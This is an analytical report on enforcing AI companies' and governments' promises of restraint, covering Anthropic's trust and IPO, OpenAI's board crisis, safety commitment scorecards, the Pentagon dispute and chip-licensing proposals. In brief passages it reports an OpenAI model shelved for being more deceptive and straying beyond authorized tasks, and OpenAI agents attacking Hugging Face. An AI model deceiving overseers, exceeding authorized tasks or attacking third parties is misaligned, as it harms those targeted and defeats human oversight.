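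The trustees' right to choose four directors also gives them less power if they leave a seat empty. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by the shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the power to break a tie.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, which stops investors from filling the trust with their allies. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees serve renewable one-year terms and must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment. But majority voting and one-year terms also mean that three trustees could drop a troublesome colleague within a year.

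In October the four sitting trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That could matter if they had to judge a model's risks against the advice of the company's scientists.

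### Who can overrule or enforce the trust

From the start, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, a provision Anthropic called a failsafe. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, based on a copy of the charter obtained from Delaware, found a special voting threshold for changing the trust's powers, but the charter did not fully resolve any of its author's earlier concerns.

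The charter in force just before the IPO had no such override. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. loops reasoned that any way around the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus on October 26, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

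Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would explain Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described in advance as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees lose their Class E stock if they leave for a competitor.

| Power | Who has it |
|---|---|
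| Elect and remove four directors | The trust, with an extra approval needed for one seat |
| Appoint trustees | The existing trustees, by majority |
| Convert the Class T share | The trust together with supermajorities of several share classes, under the charter before the flotation |
| Overrule the trust | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Sue to enforce the trust | The company, and stockholders with a large enough stake held for long enough, under the terms described in 2023 |

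The important number in those agreements is the share of employees who have to side with the founders. The founders could probably get a bare majority in most disputes, but if the agreements require 85 percent, a few hundred worried researchers might be able to protect the trustees.

Giving employees the deciding vote has some appeal because they know more than outside investors about what the company is building, and many joined because of its mission. But they also own stock. Fried and Reiter, two Harvard legal scholars whose study of these arrangements appears below, cite a prediction in a *Harvard Law Review* note that employees paid in shares will care more about profit than about a social mission.

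Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If breaking a promise raised the share price by 10 percent, a founder's stake would gain $2 billion, but the founder would keep only $400 million of that. The pledge therefore reduces a founder's personal B, the gain from breaking the promise, though it doesn't reduce any power the founder might gain.

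Nobody outside the company has a clear right to make the trustees do their job. The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries who could sue. The company and its larger stockholders have the right to enforce the trust, but they would rarely sue the trustees for being too lenient.

The public offering made it easier for shareholders to sue the directors over the company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, the minimum stake for such a suit fell from 2 percent of the company, about $28 billion at the offer price, to $2 million. People who bought shares can also sue if the company misled them about its safety practices, but they can claim losses only if the share price fell, so a breach that raised the price would give them no claim.

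The trust should gain power if the founders leave. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once Class F lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. The founders' override would presumably end too. Even if someone with no interest in Anthropic's mission acquired the Class T share, the directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But that duty leaves them a lot of discretion, so it would be a poor substitute for independent trustees.

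### Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI's board

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, study companies that take investors' money and then let self-appointed "guardians" decide how much profit to give up for a mission. They find only three companies where the mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the beginning: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. (Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these cases.)

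The usual worry about guardians is that they will do too little, because the company needs money and its founders and staff want it to grow. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss them, or reward them for pursuing the mission well, so they may hurt investors and set back their own cause. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble."

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a subsidiary board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about 20 years.

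In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's license. Consumers boycotted Unilever's products, several American states sold its securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's itself was worth. The directors had wanted to end the sales, but in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls.

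On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to join him there unless the directors resigned. Altman was back within five days, and all but one of the directors who had removed him soon left the board. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, a chance they would have lost if OpenAI had collapsed.

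Fried and Reiter argue that this too hurt both investors and safety, because the directors nearly wiped out the investors and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors. They conclude that fully protecting guardians from investors is risky and that few companies will do it. They think Anthropic may have avoided a similar crisis because a supermajority of stockholders could dismiss its guardians, a provision they call a "kill switch."

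Two failures are little evidence for this conclusion, and it's unclear that either happened because guardians had too much power. The Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a policy but did not control the business, so Unilever could work around them. OpenAI's directors had full legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone stay and work for his replacement. In terms of Myerson's model, the court deposed the leader and the captains sided with him. Both boards started conflicts they weren't strong enough to win, which fits the older worry about weak guardians at least as well.

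It is also unclear what OpenAI's directors were trying to achieve. They said they fired Altman for a lack of candor, and Fried and Reiter say only that safety was apparently part of the motive. If the directors mainly wanted a chief executive they could trust, they failed, but they didn't obviously achieve the opposite of their mission.

An override also weakens the promise it accompanies. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians less able to hurt investors but also less able to carry out their mission. Suppose organizing a vote against the trustees would cost investors 20 in delay and bad publicity. Investors would accept the trustees blocking a release worth 5, but not one worth 500. The trustees could therefore enforce promises that cost the company little, but investors would overrule them on the promises that mattered most.

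This is the same weakness as in an escrow agreement that lets the two parties release the bond together. Moving the override from investors to founders and employees doesn't remove it. Investors in a young company short of money might plausibly have rejected a trust without a way out, so the alternative could have been no trust at all. That argument is less convincing for a company that has just raised more than $100 billion from people who get almost no say in how it is run.

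### Scoring companies against their promises

A promise that no trustees enforce depends on outsiders noticing when the company breaks it. Several groups have tried to check systematically whether AI companies keep their promises.

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

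These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company with excellent security would get zero if it published nothing about its security, and one with poor security might do well because of what it published. The difference hardly matters for a reputational bond, because an audience can't punish a company for failing to protect its models unless it can tell that the company has failed.

The promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to self-restraint. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), 16 companies, and later 20, agreed to publish safety frameworks setting thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

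Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by late 2025, although the deadline had passed in February. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so the low scores partly reflect companies not doing what others already do. The study graded the written promises but did not examine whether companies had kept them.

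The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which outside experts give companies letter grades. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people. The institute has a cause to promote, but it's hard to see how that would explain the differences between companies.

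Clear promises are easier to check than these broad scores suggest. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, and published the first version of the report weeks later. Sixty British members of Parliament signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them. The lawmakers could complain because anyone could see that the report was missing, but they could not have seen whether Google had trained a model past one of its own thresholds.

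Insiders can sometimes see when a company breaks a promise, but companies may limit what they say. *What could be more topical on the EAF* reports that Anthropic used concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and gave them up only after the public criticized OpenAI for a similar practice. Such clauses make the public less likely to learn of a broken promise.

### Promises under pressure in 2026

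Anthropic's revision of its scaling policy in February 2026 is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a promise of self-restraint. The company dropped its pause commitment and began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, along with a list of safety goals on which it would grade its own progress. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

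The leaders judge both conditions themselves. A company in a close contest can nearly always argue that it isn't clearly ahead, so it would be hard to prove that it had broken this promise. The reports may still help, because the company has to describe its risks every few months and critics can quote those descriptions later. The trust was in place throughout, and the revision still went ahead. The trustees may have agreed with it, or they may have thought that replacing directors was too drastic.

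A few months later OpenAI gave up a planned release to meet its own standards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want it to do. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

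OpenAI's month-long delay of its new model is evidence that an AI company will sometimes hold back a finished product, though the cost was probably modest. OpenAI takes in about $1 billion a week. If the new model would have raised that by a tenth, the delay cost around $400 million, or about 0.05 percent of the company's value. OpenAI also had other reasons to wait. Customers don't want a deceptive model, and California was already investigating the company because its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

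On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman added they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

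OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a better model has a lower perplexity. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies could also respond by doing more reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success, which can make it much better at planning or hacking without making it better at predicting text.

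Kaplan's objection is strong, because a company could stay within the limit while improving its AI model in other ways, and so keep its promise without restraining itself. A numerical limit still gives everyone the same definite point at which to object, which Weingast's model suggests is useful.

Neither company named an enforcer or put up anything it would forfeit. Each would depend on the others to react if it broke the agreement, presumably by passing the limit themselves. That threat works only if they discover the breach quickly. A joint limit keeps a company that stops from falling behind, but it also makes secret cheating more rewarding, because only the cheater would move ahead. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that a company will promise little alone. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic accepts evaluators working inside the company but makes other steps to slow frontier AI development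 conditional on the rest of the industry joining in.

### What broken promises have cost

Anthropic's valuation rose after it dropped the pause commitment, though it should have fallen if reputation worked as a large bond. Investors valued the company at $380 billion less than two weeks before the change and at $965 billion by the end of May. In November, investors bought 1.127 billion shares in its public offering (Anthropic, 2026).

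The revision may still have cost Anthropic money despite the rise. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. A loss of 1 or 2 percent would be invisible in these figures. But nobody would conclude from them that breaking a safety promise is expensive. Some investors may even have been relieved, since a company that can't pause is less likely to miss its revenue targets.

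Those targets now matter more. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue goals, and Zinner puts Anthropic's bills for the year after September 2026 at about $70.7 billion, mostly for computing. Anthropic has enough cash to pay them, so a pause would not bankrupt it. But contracts like these have the opposite effect of a bond, because the company loses money if it keeps a promise to slow down.

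Customers' reactions are just as hard to judge. Anthropic revised its scaling policy in the same week that its dispute with the Pentagon drew wide public support, and its app became more popular. When growth slowed later in the year, Mowshowitz blamed unpopular models, rules on keeping users' data and strong competition from OpenAI, none of which is related to the scaling policy.

The evidence is a little better for staff as enforcers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on controlling superhuman AI. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received it. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave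 for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Broken promises may be part of the reason, but Anthropic was also growing quickly, and its shares looked likely to rise in value.

Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers could in principle measure the cost of a breach from that day's change in the share price, as Klick and Sitkoff did for the Hershey sale. The effect would have to be enormous to stand out from other price movements. On November 20, the shares rose from about $83 to close at $88.91, adding about $100 billion to the company's market value within hours, without any news about promises.

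Studies of other industries are more informative because they cover hundreds of cases. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for misleading accounts. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. They attribute $2.71 of this extra loss to reputation and only $0.36 to legal penalties, which suggests that reputation can be a substantial bond.

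The result is very different when a company harms someone it doesn't trade with. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties and cleanup costs, so damage to their reputation added almost nothing to the loss. Investors misled by false accounts will pay less for the company's next share issue, but people downstream of a factory were never its customers and so have no business to take away.

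Most promises to limit dangerous AI protect people other than the company's customers. A business that uses a chatbot to write software may never feel the effects of a skipped safety test, unless the resulting failure also hurts customers, as when an agent deletes their files or leaks their data. AI companies' reputations are therefore likely to enforce promises about reliability much better than promises about catastrophe.

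The promises that companies have visibly kept also required small sacrifices compared with what a company near decisive AI capability could gain. To keep them, companies published documents, appointed a director or delayed a product by a few weeks. A company's decision to pass up $400 million is weak evidence of what it would do for $400 billion, or for lasting power over its rivals. Of the promises in the record, Anthropic's pledge to pause would have required the largest sacrifice, and the company withdrew it before having to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

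The people who did punish a company had other places to work. OpenAI's staff could force its board out in 2023 because Microsoft would hire them, and Leike could resign in protest and continue the same work at Anthropic. If one company were far ahead of all the others, its engineers would have to give up the best work in the field to protest, and its customers would have to switch to a much worse product.

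## Courts against governments

A judge who rules against a company can send officers to seize its money. In the United States those officers, the marshals, work for the Justice Department, so a judge who rules against the federal government needs the government's help to enforce the order. Governments often obey anyway, even when they lose something by obeying.

### Why governments obey judges

William Landes and Richard Posner, in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975), argue that legislators want independent courts for their own benefit. Interest groups will offer more votes and campaign money for a law they expect to last. Suppose a law is worth 10 a year to dairy farmers. If it lasts forever, it is worth 200 today at 5 percent interest. Now suppose judges do whatever the current majority wants, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that a hostile majority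 will end the benefit for good. The law is then worth only 40. Judges who enforce the original bargain make the law more valuable. Legislators therefore gain by leaving them alone, even though the judges will sometimes block what the legislators want now.

Courts can make a government's promises credible only if the people in power expect to lose it someday. Mark Ramseyer argued in *The Puzzling (In)dependence of Courts* (1994) that politicians keep courts independent when they expect elections to continue but don't expect to win all of them. A government with decisive AI capability might expect to stay in power indefinitely, and then it would not need independent courts to protect its laws from a successor.

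Georg Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005) examines when a government will ignore a ruling it dislikes. In his model, the government obeys if voters support the court and are likely to notice defiance. In the enforcement condition, p is the chance that voters notice and L is the support the government would lose. In 1995, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a Bavarian rule that put a crucifix in every classroom. Bavaria passed a new law that kept the crucifixes but gave parents a way to object. The defiance was easy to notice, but the ruling was unpopular in Bavaria, so the government stood to lose little support.

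An order limiting how an army uses AI would have the opposite problem, because voters might strongly support it but never learn that the army had broken it. When a breach is visible, a ruling can at least help people act together by giving them the shared definition of a transgression that citizens in Weingast's model need.

### How often governments comply

The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states and has no police. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams found in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004) that states complied with about two-thirds of its judgments. That figure probably overstates the court's power, because it can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form, and states consent more readily when losing would do them little harm. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbors and supporting rebels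 there. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and it never paid compensation.

Human rights bodies ask governments to change how they treat their own people, which is closer to self-restraint. *The Effectiveness of the Inter-American System of Human Rights Protection* (Fernando Basch and colleagues, 2010) tracks whether states carried out 462 remedies that the system's bodies had prescribed. States fully carried out 36 percent, partly carried out 14 percent, and did nothing about the other half. They were more willing to pay victims than to prosecute officials.

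American courts have more authority over their own government, but officials have tested it. The Washington Post's *Trump officials accused of defying 1 in 3 judges who ruled against him* (2025) found that the Trump administration was accused of defying or frustrating the court in 57 of 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against it. Later counts focus on immigration. *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that judges had documented the government ignoring their orders in 1,444 immigration cases. *ICE Violated 210 Court Orders During Minnesota Immigration Crackdown* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that Minnesota's chief federal judge found 210 violations in 143 cases. He published that figure after the local US attorney disputed an earlier tally and judges rechecked their files.

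These numbers are hard to turn into a rate. Immigrants have filed many thousands of petitions, so the government may have obeyed most orders. Late hearings also count as violations, just as illegal deportations do. But some violations were serious. Raw Story's *Trump's own appointee holds his admin in contempt* (2026) describes how officials deported a 19-year-old asylum seeker to El Salvador for the second time, in violation of three court orders.

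Nicholas Parrillo's *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018) reviews the history of contempt findings against the government. Trial judges were willing to find agencies in contempt, but higher courts almost always blocked fines or imprisonment. Parrillo thinks the findings still worked because they shamed officials who cared about their professional reputations. L therefore depends on who the officials are.

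Judges can also stop believing what the government tells them. They normally presume that officials have acted properly, but *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026) documents many cases in which judges no longer did. A government that loses this presumption has to prove more of what it says, which makes later cases harder to win.

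### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic relaxed many of its usual restrictions for them but kept two. The agencies could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

By accepting these terms, the Pentagon in effect promised to restrain itself, with Anthropic as a rather weak enforcer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the limits as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

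In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

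Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Some agencies cut off access the same day. On the morning of March 4, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Later that day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk.

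### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers manipulation by "any person." Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a decision under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

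In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Section 3252 didn't cover Anthropic and gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from dealing with it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only its argument that it could not trust the company.

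The D.C. Circuit was more deferential, declining on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

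Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. Even a well-meaning supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic said it could not shut Claude down remotely. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't use old versions forever. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

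The point about new versions is fair, but every AI company shapes its models in training, and the Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. An open refusal to sell without restrictions is nearly the opposite. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling gives the government a way to coerce any contractor.

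On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It says in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November.

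### How much the courts protected Anthropic

| Penalty | What the courts did | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order for all federal agencies to stop using Claude | Lin suspended it after 27 days and later blocked it permanently | Blocked |
| Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | The same | Blocked |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Lin set it aside | No longer in force |
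| Designation under the 2018 law | The D.C. Circuit upheld it | In force |
| Loss of the Pentagon as a customer | Neither court offered protection | The Pentagon may choose its suppliers |

The government obeyed Lin's first order for five months. Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports that in early September Michael insisted Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. He was right, because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. The government did not need to disobey Lin's order because it could rely on another court.

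The blocked measures were probably the most expensive for Anthropic. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told Lin that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm.

A penalty for restraint makes the enforcement condition harder to meet. A company can avoid the penalty by giving in, so the penalty adds to B, the gain from breaking its promise. If giving in would save a $200 million contract, B is $200 million. If it would also save $3 billion in other business, B is $3.2 billion, and a bond that was large enough before may be far too small. Lin brought B back down for Anthropic by blocking the wider penalties, but the next company can't be sure of the same protection.

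Lin thought the government broke the law by punishing Anthropic for what it said. The D.C. Circuit thought the government had punished Anthropic for keeping its limits, and that this was legal. Neither court protected the restraint itself, so a company that quietly kept the same limits would have a weaker First Amendment case than one that campaigned for them.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its customers were outside the government. Investors more than doubled its valuation between February and May. The government cited the increase as evidence that the company had suffered no serious harm, but Lin attributed this to her injunction. A company that depended on defense contracts might not have survived the first 27 days.

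In a paper whose abstract LexBlog published, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt compares Anthropic with OpenAI, which had more elaborate rules to protect its mission but did not visibly resist the government. Goldblatt concludes that Amodei's conviction, not Anthropic's corporate form, explains the difference. One confrontation can't establish that, but if Goldblatt is right, the limits depend on Amodei keeping his job.

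The Pentagon's side also has a serious argument that elected officials, unlike a software supplier, answer to voters for how the country fights. Thayer (2026), in the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority worried an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation. These are good reasons to buy from someone else, and perhaps to keep Claude out of contractors' military work, but they don't explain why a contractor's unrelated office should have to stop using it.

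Allowing "all lawful uses" also relies heavily on the courts. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to have intercepted their own communications. People who don't know that an AI system is watching them would have the same difficulty. Anthropic's contract would at least have given one other party the right to object.

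### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A state's attorney general does not work for the president and can act when the federal government won't. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On December 11, 2025, Trump also tried to limit state AI laws with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

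An executive order can't cancel a state law. Congress can override state laws, as can federal agencies that Congress has authorized to do so, and judges can strike them down if they conflict with federal law or the Constitution. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep general laws against fraud and harm to consumers and children.

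Of the laws at risk, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act may matter most for promises of self-restraint. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer doesn't follow its own. The law therefore turns a voluntary promise into one that a public official can enforce. The penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The law also would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, because a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Until it does, though, it must follow the published version.

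If Congress adopted the White House's proposal, attorneys general would probably lose this power. They could still enforce their states' consumer protection laws, one of the two kinds of law behind California's suit against OpenAI, but OpenAI could argue that a lawsuit over how it tests models in effect regulates AI development. Charity law seems safest because it applies to an AI nonprofit just as it does to a hospital, but it doesn't help with companies such as Anthropic that have no nonprofit.

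### One regulator or many

The first argument for a single national regulator is the cost of complying with different state laws. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and a developer can't easily train a different model for each state. The strictest large state could therefore set policy for people who can't vote there. A national regulator could also hire specialists whom few states could afford, see classified intelligence about foreign AI projects, and impose penalties large enough to matter. If the United States and China ever agreed to slow down together, the federal government would need authority over every American developer to comply with the agreement.

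The main objection is that a single regulator may choose not to act. Suppose a federal regulator would detect and punish a breach 40 percent of the time. If two states would each do so 30 percent of the time, and their failures were independent, at least one would act 51 percent of the time. Their failures wouldn't be entirely independent, since both states might rely on the same whistleblower, but a California official has different voters and ambitions from a federal one. The dispute with Anthropic also shows that the federal government may punish a company for restraint, and a regulator under the same president could do so more easily by denying a license.

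In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from state laws against predatory lending. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019), by Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar, found that in states with such laws, national banks then made more loans with penalties for early repayment, relative to national banks elsewhere. Where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors also turned to riskier terms, although state law still bound them. The case is more a warning about removing state rules without an equally strict federal replacement than about national regulation itself.

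Congress could instead write one set of rules and let the states help enforce it. It did this for medical privacy in 2009 by allowing state attorneys general to sue under the federal law. Developers would have a single rulebook, and a president who lost interest in it could not stop every case. A state can also collect a penalty from a company through its own courts and officers, without federal marshals. The state would have more trouble with a federal contractor, which can often move such a case to federal court and may argue that it was following the government's instructions.

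## Proposed arrangements for a holder of decisive AI capability

A court can make a company pay because the state behind the court is stronger than the company. A court would not have that advantage over a company or government with decisive AI capability. Researchers have proposed several arrangements that might still hold it to its promises, mostly by leaving something it needs under others' control. The evidence for these arrangements consists of models, legal analysis and a few partial precedents.

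| Proposal | What others hold | What triggers the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips | Keys that the promisor's chips need to keep running | The key holders decline to renew a license |
| Data centers abroad | The promisor's chips, on the host country's land | The host learns of a breach |
| Deterrence by sabotage | The ability to damage data centers in the promisor's own country | A rival sees a bid for dominance |
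| Pledged wealth | A legal claim on the promisor's future profits | The promisor refuses to pay |
| Technology sharing | The ability to rejoin the race | The leader stops sharing |
| Law-following AI | Nothing, since the restraint is inside the promisor's own AI | Someone gives the AI an unlawful order |

### Chips that need permission to run

AI chips suit escrow better than most of what an AI developer owns, because they are scarce and hard to copy. The developer could even keep the chips in its own buildings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes cryptographic keys that serve as licenses, each unlocking a set amount of computation. Once a chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a pause button, because a government could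 use it to halt AI development on chips already installed.

A court has to act before a company loses anything, but an enforcer that licenses computing can punish a breach by letting the license expire. If each license lasts 30 days, a promisor that breaks its word has at most 30 days of computing left.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the license holder could be a regulator or the other party to an agreement, and could deliver licenses on a physical drive to chips with no internet connection. But a single holder might take a bribe, or demand favors for each renewal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes dividing this power by having chips start a large training run only after every party approves it. This gives each party a veto, even over harmless projects.

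A less strict rule would require approval from any three of five key holders, such as four governments and an international agency. The chips could then keep running even if two holders lost their keys or refused out of spite, but two corrupt holders could not keep them running by themselves.

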